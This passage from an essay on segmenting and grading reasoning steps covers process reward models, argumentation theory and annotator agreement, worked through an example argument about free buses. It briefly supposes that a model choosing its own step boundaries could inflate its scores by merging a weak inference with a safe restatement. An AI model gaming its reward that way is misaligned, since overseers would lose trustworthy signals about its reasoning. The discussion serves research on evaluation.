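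This shows that a reward model trained on arbitrary cuts can be useful. It doesn't rule out that better cuts would help, because the datasets also differed in size, in which model wrote the solutions and in how the labels were produced. Testing the hypothesis would require keeping the solutions and the labelling method the same and moving only the boundaries. It may also matter that the pieces were about as long as steps made by fixed rules. Perhaps a cut in a strange place does little harm as long as the pieces are neither tiny nor huge.

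The evidence on step length is a little better, because Hu and colleagues tried merging different numbers of neighbouring steps. If all the steps are merged, the whole solution becomes one step with the label of its ending, and the process reward model becomes an outcome reward model. The distinction between process and outcome supervision therefore depends partly on how long the steps are.

Merging steps in pairs always helped, but with windows of up to four steps the benefit depended on the training method. For a method that learns to rank steps against one another, the gain disappeared on a set of grade-school problems, and the model did worse on a harder set than it had without merging. Hu and colleagues suggest that large windows hide how each step depends on the one before, and they recommend a window of two or three steps. They only added coarse steps to fine ones, so they didn't test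 coarse steps alone.

Merging by number works especially badly on the bus passage. Pairing the sentences joins (3) with (4) and (5) with (6), which puts the objection in one step and the reply in the next.

### Cuts where the model is unsure

Some methods use the model's own uncertainty to divide a trace into steps. Zheng and colleagues describe one, called AdaptiveStep, that begins a new step where the model is least confident as it writes. The idea is that a model is most uncertain where it has a real decision to make.

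Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its bets over the next token. At position $k$ it is

$$E_k = -\sum_i p(x_{k,i}) \log p(x_{k,i}),$$

where $p(x_{k,i})$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th possible token. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is about 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 0.99, it is about 0.06. Ding and colleagues find the five tokens with the highest entropy in a response, drop any that come within ten tokens of one they have kept, and cut at the rest. They cite earlier work in which entropy often jumped at words like "however" and "wait". In the bus passage, "So" and "But" would be natural candidates.

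They then tested what happens if the cuts go elsewhere. They trained a small mathematics model with reinforcement learning, giving every token in a segment the score that an existing process reward model gave the segment, plus an adjustment for the final answer. Only the rule for placing the cuts changed:

| How they placed the cuts | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.4% |
| At equal intervals | 29.8% |
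| At jumps in entropy | 64.4% |
| No step scores, final answer only | 61.2% |

Before this training, the model scored 49.8% with four worked examples to follow. So step scores with badly placed cuts seem to have severely damaged the model's performance, and even well-placed cuts added only 3.2 points to what it could learn from final answers.

Ding and colleagues suggest that a badly placed segment often contains both correct and incorrect reasoning, so its score misleads the model in the same way as a single score for a whole response. This probably explains part of the result. But a result of 2.4% looks more like a breakdown in training than the effect of slightly muddled labels, and their method was prone to breakdowns. When they changed only how they standardised the step scores, accuracy rose for a while and then fell to nearly zero. They report a single figure for each cutting rule,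 without repeated runs. The rules may also have produced different numbers of segments, because dropping neighbouring tokens can leave fewer than five cuts. The results are good evidence that boundaries can matter a great deal, but the exact numbers may not hold in other settings.

Arbitrary cuts were harmless for Luo and colleagues but disastrous for Ding and colleagues, possibly because the two projects used the pieces differently. Luo and colleagues attached each label to a point in the solution and trained a reward model on pieces cut in the same arbitrary way. Ding and colleagues took a reward model that someone else had trained, used it to score fragments that might start or stop in the middle of a calculation, and then spread each score over all the words in the fragment. A bad boundary can do more damage in the second case. If this explanation is right, how precise boundaries need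 to be depends on how the labels will be used.

Uncertainty is also an unreliable guide to the structure of an argument. In sentence (1), a model might give "poor residents" and "poor people" similar probabilities, though the choice doesn't affect the argument. It might produce (6) with almost no uncertainty, since essays about free buses usually end that way, even though (6) is where the writer goes from what would happen to what the city should do. The boundaries also depend on the model as well as the text. Two models that assign different probabilities would divide the same essay in different places, and an essay by a person has no entropies until somebody runs a model over it.

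### Counting only the sentences that do some work

A simpler way to handle lines like "Let's count the legs:" is to leave them out, as *Free Energy Heuristics* does by counting only inferences, computations and substantive claims. The paper studies what happens when models reason for longer, so it needed a count that would be comparable across very different responses. On questions without a settled answer, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points. This is an effect of how much the models wrote, however the text is divided into steps. The main analysis used the length requested from each model instead of the number of steps counted, because the count depends partly on how the model reacts to the question.

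The rule is clearly better than line breaks for prose, but it only determines which sentences count. It doesn't divide a sentence that contains two inferences or join a reason to its conclusion. Sentence (4) is also awkward, because it contains a substantive claim that the writer doesn't accept.

### Three ways to cut the bus passage

Someone marking the bus passage would probably divide it by sentence, by claim with its reasons, or by objection with its reply.

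Cutting by sentence gives six steps. It leads a marker to check whether each sentence is true, so the marker will probably notice that the writer gives no evidence for (1). It works less well when the sentences are fine in isolation. Some people do say that the money should go on extra buses, so (4) is true, and an extra bus is no use to someone who can't pay for it, so (5) is also true. A marker could approve both without asking whether (5) answers (4).

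If we divide the text by claim, (1) and (2) belong together, because (1) is the reason for (2). The next claim is that free buses would mean fewer cars. The writer never quite says this, but (2) and (3) are plainly there to support it. A marker who reads these two sentences together may see that the new passengers are people who couldn't afford a bus fare, and that many of them may not have a car. The last claim is (6), and a marker who lists the reasons for it can see that none of them covers the cost of abolishing fares. These steps overlap, because (2) is the conclusion of one and a reason in another, so no rule that cuts the text into separate pieces can produce them.

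Dividing the argument by objection groups (4) with (5) and leaves (1), (2), (3) and (6) as the main case. This makes it much easier to see that the objection compares two ways of spending money, while the reply only mentions some people whom one of those ways would not help. But the main case becomes a single large step, so a marker who rejects it has not said which part is wrong.

| Flaw | By sentence | By claim with its reasons | By objection with its reply |
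|---|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence for (1) | easy to see | inside a larger step | inside a larger step |
| The new passengers may have no cars | easy to miss | easy to see | inside a larger step |
| The reply does not compare the two ways of spending the money | easy to miss | easy to miss if only supporting reasons count | easy to see |

A careful marker who reads the earlier sentences could find all of these flaws under any of these ways of dividing the argument into steps. A marker going sentence by sentence might reject (3) because it doesn't fit the people in (1), but would label it only "incorrect". Someone reading the labels couldn't then tell whether the marker thought (3) was false, or true but irrelevant to these passengers.

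Where we draw the boundaries therefore limits which standards we can apply. Sentence (1) contains no inference, so a marker who takes it alone can ask whether it is true but not whether it is well supported. The pair (1) and (2) contains an inference, so the marker can ask about support. The pair (4) and (5) contains an exchange, which raises another question. Boundaries and standards are still separate problems, but a decision about one can rule out answers to the other.

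One response is to use several sizes of step at once. Zheng and colleagues propose reward models that give small rewards for lines and larger ones for the logic of a whole block. For the bus passage, this might mean checking whether each sentence is true, each claim is supported and each reply answers the objection. This seems sensible to me only if someone also says how to combine the verdicts, because a passage of only true sentences can still be a bad argument.

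They also suggest that a model could learn to mark where its own steps begin and end with a special token. This would adapt to each domain without new rules, but it could also let the model raise its scores without reasoning better. For instance, if a merged step takes the label of its last part, a model could learn to put a weak inference in the same step as a safe restatement that follows it.

### Units from linguistics and argument mining

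Linguists were dividing prose into units long before anyone wanted to reward a model for each unit it wrote. William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out an influential method in *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (1988). Its smallest units, which researchers now call elementary discourse units, are roughly clauses. An analyst links neighbouring units by relations such as evidence, condition or concession, then links the resulting passages in the same way until one tree covers the whole text. In most relations, one part (the nucleus) is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other (the satellite) supports it in some way.

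These units can be smaller than sentences. Sentence (4) contains at least two, because "if spent on extra buses" states a condition on the rest. Some versions of the scheme also separate "Some say" from what these people say. That would help a marker here, because whether people make the objection is a different question from whether it is right, and a single label on the whole sentence doesn't distinguish between them.

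In argument mining, researchers train programs to find arguments in text. The units are called argument components. A typical scheme for persuasive essays has a major claim (the writer's overall position), claims and premises, with links showing which components support or attack others. In the bus passage, (6) is the major claim, (1) supports (2), (4) attacks (6), and (5) attacks (4). Text that plays no part in the argument, such as the announcement "Let's count the legs:", would get no label. Links can also connect components that are not next to each other, as when (6) rests on (1) to (3) even though the objection and reply come in between.

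The labels aren't always obvious, and readers don't fully agree on where components begin and end. Sentence (2) is a claim in relation to (1) and a premise in relation to (6), so a scheme that allows only one label per component needs a rule for which relation takes priority. Still, these units are much closer to what an essay reader would recognise as a step than units based on line breaks or entropy.

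They don't supply a standard of correctness, however, since bad arguments have claims and premises too. An analyst who marks (1) as evidence for (2) has identified what the writer is trying to do, but hasn't judged whether the evidence is any good.

### Why the stages of writing don't help

All of these rules divide a text that already exists. Dividing the process of writing it may be no easier. Linda Flower and John Hayes studied people who thought aloud as they wrote, and in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981) they argued against dividing writing into successive stages of planning, drafting and revising. They distinguish planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing, but say that a writer can turn to any of these processes at any time and that one can take place inside another.

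Suppose the writer of the bus passage first writes (1), (2) and (3), followed by (5), "But an extra bus is no use to someone who cannot pay." She rereads and realises nobody has mentioned extra buses. So she plans a sentence to introduce the objection, writes it as (4), puts it before (5), and checks that the two fit together. She has reviewed, planned, drafted and reviewed again within a minute or so, while drafting one paragraph. Dividing her work by stage would give many short stretches, some nested inside others, instead of three long ones.

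The order of writing also matters, because she wrote (5) before (4). A process reward model would read them in the order of the finished passage, with (4) first. A judge who followed the order of writing would read (5) first, as a reply to an objection that wasn't there yet. Calling (5) a mistake at that point would be harsh, because it only needed another sentence in front of it.

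## What makes it hard to call a step in an essay or debate correct?

Sentence (3) of the bus passage is "More people on buses means fewer cars." To label it, a marker has to know how the extra passengers would otherwise have travelled. If they would have driven, there will be fewer cars. But the passage began with residents who can't afford the fare, and some of them probably walk, cycle or stay at home. If most of the new passengers are like that, the number of cars will barely change. So (3) is a reasonable claim about buses in general, but it is doubtful for these passengers, and the marker can't tell from the passage how they used to travel.

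Sentences (4) and (6) are also hard to judge, for different reasons. The writer disagrees with the view in (4), that the money would do more if spent on extra buses, but including it improves the passage. Sentence (6), that the city should abolish fares, doesn't follow from the sentences before it, because none of them is about what the city ought to want.

### Good reasons that new information can overturn

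John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* argues that much of our everyday reasoning is good without being deductive. In a deduction, you can't rationally deny the conclusion without denying a premise. But suppose we have seen many swans, all of them white, and conclude that all swans are white. If we then see a black swan in Australia, we have to give up the conclusion, though it is still reasonable to believe that every swan we saw earlier was white. Philosophers call an inference defeasible if it gives good reason for its conclusion but can be overturned by further information, which they call a defeater.

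A defeater can work in two ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The black swan is one, and so is the testimony of Herbert, an ornithologist who says that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater stops a reason from supporting the conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. If a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent, we lose our reason to believe what he told us about swans, although he might still be right.

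Either kind could affect the inference from more passengers to fewer cars. Traffic counts showing that a similar town had as many cars on its roads after abolishing fares as before would be a rebutting defeater. A survey in which most new passengers said they used to walk would be an undercutting one. Traffic might still fall for some other reason, but the extra passengers would no longer give us much reason to expect it. A marker who can only write "incorrect" can't record this difference. To repair the argument after the survey, the writer needs a new reason to expect fewer cars, and after the traffic counts the writer also has to explain why this city would be different.

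Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Once we learn that Herbert is incompetent, we can go back to believing that all swans are white. In the bus passage, (4) gives a reason against (6), and if (5) answers (4), then (6) regains its support. But sometimes defeat is circular. Pollock imagines that we are in a windowless room when Jones, whom we trust, comes in and says it is raining. Smith, whom we trust just as much, follows him and says it isn't. Each report defeats the other, and Pollock thinks we should believe neither. Debates often reach this point when each side cites a competent study, and then neither conclusion stands even though nobody has reasoned badly.

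So "correct" could mean that the premises are a good reason for the conclusion, or that the conclusion is also still supported given everything else we know. After the trip to Australia, the inference about white swans is still correct in the first sense but not in the second. A label based only on the prefix can show, at most, that nothing has defeated the step so far.

Good defeasible steps also can't be combined as safely as lines of algebra. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, we have an excellent reason to think that any given ticket will lose. But if we conclude this about every ticket, it follows that no ticket will win, which is false. Pollock's solution is to conclude only that each ticket will very probably lose. Essays have fewer steps, but the same problem arises. If five independent steps each have a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 0.59, so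 a marker could reasonably approve each step and still seriously doubt the whole argument.

### What entitles the writer to take the step

In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin describes the parts of a step in more detail. A step begins with a claim, such as "Harry is a British subject." If someone asks what we have to go on, we give data, such as the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger may accept this and still ask how it supports the claim. More data won't help, because the same question would arise about them. We need a warrant, a general statement that authorises the move from data to claim, such as "a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject." We may also need a qualifier, such as "presumably", to show how strongly the warrant supports the claim, and a rebuttal to name the exceptions.

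The remaining part of Toulmin's model is backing. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the model, as our answer to someone who doubts the warrant itself. In Harry's case, the backing would be the law on nationality.

Here is how the model might apply to the step that involves (3):

- Claim: there will be fewer cars.
- Data: free buses would carry more people, which is sentence (2).
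- Warrant: more people on buses means fewer cars, which is sentence (3).
- Backing: travel surveys from places where more people have started taking the bus.
- Qualifier: presumably.
- Rebuttal: unless the new passengers used to walk or stay at home.

The writer gives only the data and the warrant, and leaves out both the claim and the exception, which (1) makes quite likely. I think this explains why (3) seems both reasonable and doubtful. It is a decent general rule, but this case may well be an exception.

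A marker who checks (3) as a statement of fact will miss this. But it isn't always obvious which sentences are warrants, and Toulmin accepts that the same sentence can give information in one situation and authorise a step in another. In a chapter described by Hitchcock and Verheij, James Klumpp says that students in his field, speech communication, have great difficulty telling data from warrants. Annotators would probably have the same trouble.

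The missing qualifier also makes the step hard to judge. Bermejo-Luque (2020), in *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, gives the example "John's car is in front of his home; so, he's at home." The reasoning is bad if the speaker means that John must be at home, but good if the speaker means that he is presumably at home. She quotes Hitchcock's observation that arguers only occasionally include a word like "presumably", and that people drawing a conclusion for themselves are typically unaware of how conclusively they are drawing it. The marker therefore has to guess how strong a claim the writer of (3) meant to make, and the verdict may depend on that guess.

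On Toulmin's model, a correct step would have true data, a warrant with good backing, a qualifier no stronger than the warrant allows, and no exception that applies. Standards for good backing vary by field. A lawyer can cite a statute, while someone else might need census figures or a biological classification. Critics object that this leaves specialists free to set whatever standards they like. Essays also pose a more practical problem because they rarely stay within one field. The effect of fares on ridership is a question for transport economists, the cost of abolishing fares is a matter of public finance, and who should bear that cost is a political question. Thomas Goodnight, another contributor to the collection, proposes that arguers should also justify their choice of field. That would help a reader of the bus passage, but it would give a marker another inference to judge.

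### Premises that nobody wrote down

To get to (6), the writer needs a premise about what the city should value. At least three are possible:

1. The city should spend its transport money on whatever most reduces traffic.
2. The city should make sure that nobody is too poor to take the bus.
3. The city should spend its money where it does the most good overall.

Under the first premise, (3) is central and (5) is almost irrelevant, because extra buses might persuade more drivers to leave their cars at home even if they don't help people who can't pay. Under the second, (5) is a strong reply and (3) hardly matters, but free passes for poor residents might work just as well as free buses for everyone. Under the third, both sentences matter but aren't enough, because the writer hasn't addressed the cost. So we can't say how good a reply (5) is until we know which premise (6) depends on.

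The same data can support different claims when the warrant changes. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an entry from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, combines Harry's birth in Bermuda with a new warrant, that the island can be uncomfortably hot and humid, to conclude that Harry knows how to behave in a humid climate.

Some unstated premises are questions of fact, which research might settle, but others are about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* discusses an animal welfare charity official who supported a prison sentence for a man who organised dog fights, because the usual minor penalties would not be a sufficient deterrent. The official assumes that prison would deter people more effectively, which is a question of fact, and that penalties should deter people. Someone who thinks that penalties should be about restitution could accept all the facts and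 still reject the conclusion. Similarly, two people could agree on every figure in the city's transport budget and disagree about (6). If one of them marks it incorrect, we can't tell from the label whether they have found a flaw in the reasoning or just have different politics.

Common advice is to be charitable and choose the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible, often by adding the weakest premise that connects the reasons to the conclusion. This is a sensible way to avoid attacking claims the writer never meant to make. But a marker who cares most about poverty may find the second premise the most credible, while one who cares most about congestion may prefer the first. Even a clear and cogent reconstruction may not be what the writer had in mind. Trudy Govier warns in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that charity can lead us to rework an argument until it fits our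 own views.

### Good moves that are not claims

(4) is a good move because the objection is serious, readers are likely to think of it, and the writer puts it fairly and then tries to answer it. It is also true that some people think the money should go on extra buses, but that isn't what makes the move good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that an argument in the full sense must deal with objections and alternative views, as well as give reasons and a conclusion. If he is right, leaving out (4) would be a fault, although there would be no sentence to mark wrong.

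The value of (4) also depends on what comes after it. If the passage stopped there, the writer would have raised a good objection to free buses and left it unanswered. A marker who has read only as far as (4) can say whether it is fair, but not whether the writer makes good use of it. (Some people would go further and judge the whole argument by the objections it survives.)

Definitions are also hard to call correct. A debater might begin, "By free buses we mean no fares at any time of day." This is a decision about how to use words, so it is odd to call it true or false, but it can be done badly. If the debater defined "poor residents" as "people the fare keeps off the buses", sentence (1) would become true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how many such people there are. Framing can matter just as much. "The question tonight is who gets left behind" makes hardly any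 claim about buses, but it encourages the audience to adopt the second premise about values without hearing an argument for it.

A marker who looks only for statements can also miss an argument. In Bermejo-Luque's example, "I promise I'll take care, don't worry," the speaker makes a promise and then a request, but offers the promise as a reason not to worry.

### Acceptable to whom, and sufficient for what?

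Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed a simpler test in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), and teachers of everyday reasoning have widely adopted it. The premises should be acceptable (true or otherwise reasonable to accept), relevant (they give the conclusion at least some support), and sufficient (they give it enough support). After thirty years of criticism of the test, Blair argues in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria still have a place, but in "much-modified roles".

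The test is useful for labelling because a marker can say which condition a step fails. In the bus passage, (1) is clearly relevant to (2), but the writer offers no evidence for (1). The reasons for (6) aren't sufficient on any of the three views about what the city should value. However, annotators who agree about what is wrong with a step may still label it differently if they use different schemes. Johnson and Blair treat an irrelevant reason as a failure of relevance, while Pineau, in *Understanding Fallacies on Toulmin's Layout of Argument*, argues that on Toulmin's model the flaw is in the warrant, not the data.

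Acceptability also depends on the audience. Allen (2013) examines Govier's version of the criterion, which requires that it be "reasonable for the person to whom the argument is addressed to accept" the premises. At a meeting of bus users, people may know from experience that fares keep some of their neighbours at home. A finance committee might reasonably ask for figures. Sentence (1) would then be acceptable when addressed to the bus users but not to the committee, even though its truth and the evidence for it are the same in both cases.

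The judgment also depends on whether annotators accept unsupported claims by default. *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) argues that we accept what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. An annotator who followed this rule and knew nothing about transport would accept (1), but might reject it if the instructions required evidence. Many debate formats also forbid new arguments in the closing speech, so a true and relevant point can be out of order if a speaker saves it for the end.

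How much support is sufficient depends on what we are deciding. The argument in the passage might justify a month's trial on one route but not abolishing fares permanently. Sometimes reasons are sufficient only as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder case in which a witness says the accused pulled the trigger, the bullet came from his gun, and he had written that he would "get" the victim. None of these proves his guilt, but together they may make it likely. A marker who judged each reason separately could fail every step of a good argument.

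There are also many acceptable ways to argue for the same thing. Another writer might defend free buses by pointing out that passengers board faster when nobody has to pay, and never mention cars. Leaving out cars wouldn't be a mistake, so we couldn't detect errors in either essay by comparing it with the other.

These accounts agree fairly well about where the step to fewer cars is weak, but they describe the weakness differently:

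| Account | A step is correct if | The step from more passengers to fewer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pollock | the premises are a good reason and nothing else we know defeats it | good until we learn that the new passengers used to walk |
| Toulmin | the data are true, the warrant has backing, the claim has a suitable qualifier and no exception applies | needs "presumably", and (1) suggests an exception |
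| Johnson and Blair | the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | relevant, but not sufficient without knowing how the passengers used to travel |

### Can we add premises until every good argument is valid?

These accounts may be more complicated than they need to be. According to deductivism, everyday arguments look different from proofs mainly because people leave out premises, and every good argument is deductively valid once the missing premises are put back.

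In *Johnson on the Metaphysics of Argument*, Groarke (2002) defends a careful version of this view. To assess an argument, we first look for premises the arguer could plausibly have taken for granted. If none fits, we add "If P, then C", where P is the stated premises and C is the conclusion. The arguer can hardly object, because someone who rejected this conditional couldn't have concluded C from P. The argument is now valid, so we only have to decide whether its premises are acceptable.

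Groarke has good answers to some standard objections. One objection is that arguments can be weak or strong, while validity is all or nothing. Take the argument that someone must be guilty because witnesses say they saw him commit the crime. Groarke adds the premise that the witnesses are telling the truth. The argument is then valid, and its strength depends on how plausible that premise is, given the number of witnesses and their reliability. Another objection is that there can be good arguments on both sides. Groarke imagines that Louis says he saw one person commit the crime and Paula says she saw another. With the added premises, both arguments are valid, and both have plausible premises.

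Deductivists can also account for defeaters. They would add to the bus passage the premise that the new passengers would otherwise have driven, which is the assumption a marker ought to question. The survey of people who used to walk would then be evidence against this premise, instead of breaking the link between the premises and the conclusion. If the method worked generally, we could judge the inferences in essays by the same standard as lines of algebra.

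It works less well for (6). We can make the argument valid by adding a suitably worded version of any of the three premises about what the city should value, and the facts it requires. People who disagreed about whether (6) follows will now disagree about which premise the writer meant and whether it is true. This helps us see what the dispute is about, but it doesn't give us a way to settle it.

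Adding missing premises also removes most of the information from the verdict on the inference. Govier points out that we can always make an argument valid this way, so logic would help us reconstruct arguments but not tell good ones from bad ones. Her counterexample is "Roses are red, violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue." Groarke replies by adding the premise that if roses are red and violets are blue, then Ed loves Sue, and says that this premise is unacceptable. His reply is coherent, but it makes an absurd inference valid. If annotators labelled a dataset this way, they would label every inference correct. All the useful labels would be on the premises, many of which the annotators would have written themselves. The Isabelle labels had a similar weakness, since a step could follow from a bad translation of the problem.

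There is also no single right way to fill a gap. Govier notes that the number of possible additions is indefinitely large, so a false premise in one reconstruction doesn't show that the original argument was bad. Filling a gap can also take many premises. Govier tries to complete a short argument by Toulmin and June Goodfield. They argue that the chemist Lavoisier helped to create our common-sense ideas about matter, so common sense in Voltaire's time was different, so we should be suspicious when it seems obvious that fire is not a substance. Govier adds five premises, including one about when two sets of common-sense beliefs can be identical, and says that even these may not be enough.

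A deductivist might try to avoid long lists of premises by putting "presumably" into the conditional. The argument about cars would then go:

1. If free buses carry more people, there will presumably be fewer cars.
2. Free buses would carry more people.
3. So there will presumably be fewer cars.

This is valid. Then the survey shows that most of the new passengers used to walk. Line 2 is still true, but we no longer want to assert line 3, so we have to reject line 1. That is odd, because we included "presumably" to allow for exceptions, so one exception shouldn't refute the rule. The deductivist can reply that "presumably" means "given everything we know", which would make line 1 reasonable before the survey and unreasonable after it. But then, to judge line 1, we have to answer our original question of whether more passengers are a good reason to expect fewer cars, given everything we know.

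Bermejo-Luque rejects the claims that a conclusion follows only if it follows necessarily and that we must interpret all everyday arguments as deductive. She thinks a weaker claim, that we can rebuild arguments deductively to assess them, would be harmless. This seems the right approach for markers, because writing down the missing premise is often a good way to find what needs checking, as long as they don't credit the essay for the resulting validity.

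### Why a rule can't just be another premise

There is a further limit on what we can achieve by adding premises. In Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of an argument from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.
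- (Z) So those two sides have the same length.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and Achilles writes it down, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still not Z. Months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one written steps and says there are millions more to come.

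The trouble is that a person can accept any number of premises without drawing a conclusion from them. Adding another premise doesn't change this, because they still have to make the inference. This fits Toulmin's view that warrants are licences to infer rather than more data.

Some critics, including Govier, have used Carroll's story to argue against deductivism, but I don't think the story is enough on its own. A deductivist can add "If P, then C" as a premise and keep one rule for inferring C from P and "If P, then C". The story shows that this rule can't be only a premise, but not that we also need special rules for reasoning about buses or witnesses. Bermejo-Luque cites a related reply by Castañeda and Botting that even if the added conditional has a different role from the other premises, we can still use it when we reconstruct an argument to assess it.

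Nobody can fully follow a labelling instruction to make every assumption explicit, because a reader can always ask for one more. Annotators therefore have to accept some steps that no written rule covers. The programmers of a proof assistant decide in advance which steps need no further justification, and the kernel accepts no others without it. Essay markers have no such list, so they may stop asking for assumptions at different points.

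### Which of these problems also occur in mathematics?

The Tortoise's example is a step in Euclid, so these problems also arise in mathematics. Euclid's proof has an unstated premise. He builds an equilateral triangle by drawing two circles and using a point where they cross, but he never shows that they do cross. Later mathematicians added assumptions that guarantee it. In mathematics, people usually agree on whether a proposed addition fills the gap. The bus passage is harder to repair because each way of filling the gap changes what the argument is about.

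Mathematicians also write many steps that aren't claims. "Let $x$ be the numerator" introduces a name, and a proof by contradiction begins by assuming something the writer intends to reject, rather like (4). We may need to read on to see why such a step is useful, but later text can't make a valid deduction invalid. The audience also affects how much of the proof the writer should spell out, since experts accept larger gaps than students, but it doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

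People often use defeasible inference when looking for a proof, but they can't rely on it in the finished deduction. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, which is a reason to suspect that it always does. At $n=40$ it gives 1681, which is $41 \times 41$. It would be harsh to penalise a model for making such a sensible guess in a reasoning trace. In a proof, however, the step "so it always gives a prime" would have been wrong even before anyone tried $n=40$.

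Two writers can both argue well about bus fares and reach opposite conclusions, perhaps because the evidence is mixed or because they value different things. In mathematics, a theorem can have several proofs, just as a policy can have several good arguments in its favour, but if the axioms are consistent, no correct proof can reach the opposite conclusion.

Disagreement about values is the main difficulty. Mathematicians sometimes disagree about which axioms to accept, but they can state the axioms a proof uses and agree that the theorem follows from them. An essay writer could similarly say, "If the city's top priority should be making sure that nobody is too poor to take the bus, it should abolish fares." That would make the inference easier to judge, and a reader might point out that free passes for poor residents would achieve this more cheaply. But to decide whether to abolish fares,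 the council would still need to know whether to accept that priority.

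## How far do expert readers agree about steps?

Suppose two readers mark the same 100 steps from essays on bus fares. Each approves 90 steps and rejects ten. They give the same verdict on 82, but only one of these is a step they both reject. They could have agreed this often without reading the essays. If each approved nine steps in ten at random, the chance that both approved a given step would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both rejected it would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so we would expect them to agree on 82 steps.

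Researchers usually correct for this. The most common measure for two readers is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of steps on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect by chance. Our two readers get (0.82 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0. If they had agreed on 94 steps, they would have got 0.67, and perfect agreement gives 1. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two readers. Alpha can also treat a small disagreement on a scale as less serious than a large one.

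Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020) reports that annotators agreed about claims 78.65% of the time, but alpha was only 0.55. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 52%.

Kappa can also understate how well readers agree. Suppose two readers each approve 98 of 100 steps but never reject the same one. They agree on 96 steps, yet kappa is slightly below 0. With so few rejections, a different judgment on one or two steps would change kappa greatly. Readers may therefore get a low kappa on good essays even if they would agree well about bad ones.

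### Mathematicians judging proofs and solutions

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

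The difference between the two fields suggests that they have different standards, because applied mathematicians have no obvious reason to be more careless. It might also mean that some applied mathematicians had less practice with this kind of proof. The difference in confidence is easier to explain, because a reader can point to a gap but can't be sure of not having missed one.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. They regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

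Both studies asked about whole arguments. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues had three experts look for the first faulty step in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three agreed, among the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept:

| Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
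|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| Competition (MATH) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These figures overstate agreement, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all of them because no three experts out of five could agree. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, so they must have agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions. The experts had doctoral-level training, had passed an exam for the job, and had reference solutions to consult.

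Some of this disagreement is probably about where an error is, not whether there is one. Experts who think a solution is correct all give the same answer, but those who find an error agree only if they also choose the same step. In the square-root example, one marker might blame the line that squares both sides, and another the last line, where the solver should have tested the two values. Zheng and colleagues don't correct these figures for chance agreement, but the correction would matter less here than for a yes-or-no question, because two people choosing at random from a nine-step solution will rarely pick the same step.

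When Uesato and colleagues checked grade-school maths solutions, both raters found an error in 7.9% of one model's solutions with the right answer, and at least one did in 31.7%. The raters therefore agreed about 76.2% of these solutions, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If they found errors equally often, kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.25. So agreement can be poor even in easy mathematics, at least when raters have to decide which mistakes are "major" and solutions with wrong answers have already been excluded.

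Other mathematics datasets provide less evidence about agreement. Lightman and colleagues required 75% agreement from their labellers as a pass mark, which doesn't show how often the labellers later agreed with one another. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators for *Hard2Verify*, and each solution went through one round of labelling and three of review to resolve disagreements. This should catch many slips, but their account of the process includes no agreement coefficient, and even perfect agreement after three reviews would not show how often two annotators working independently would have agreed.

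*MathDebugger* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 to 0.88 for two kinds of flawed mathematics question, those that lack a necessary condition and those that describe something unrealistic. These values measure agreement about whole questions rather than steps. The project also excluded the work of any annotator who matched the consensus less than 90% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove careless annotators, but it would also remove a careful one who kept disagreeing with the majority.

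### Finding the structure of an essay

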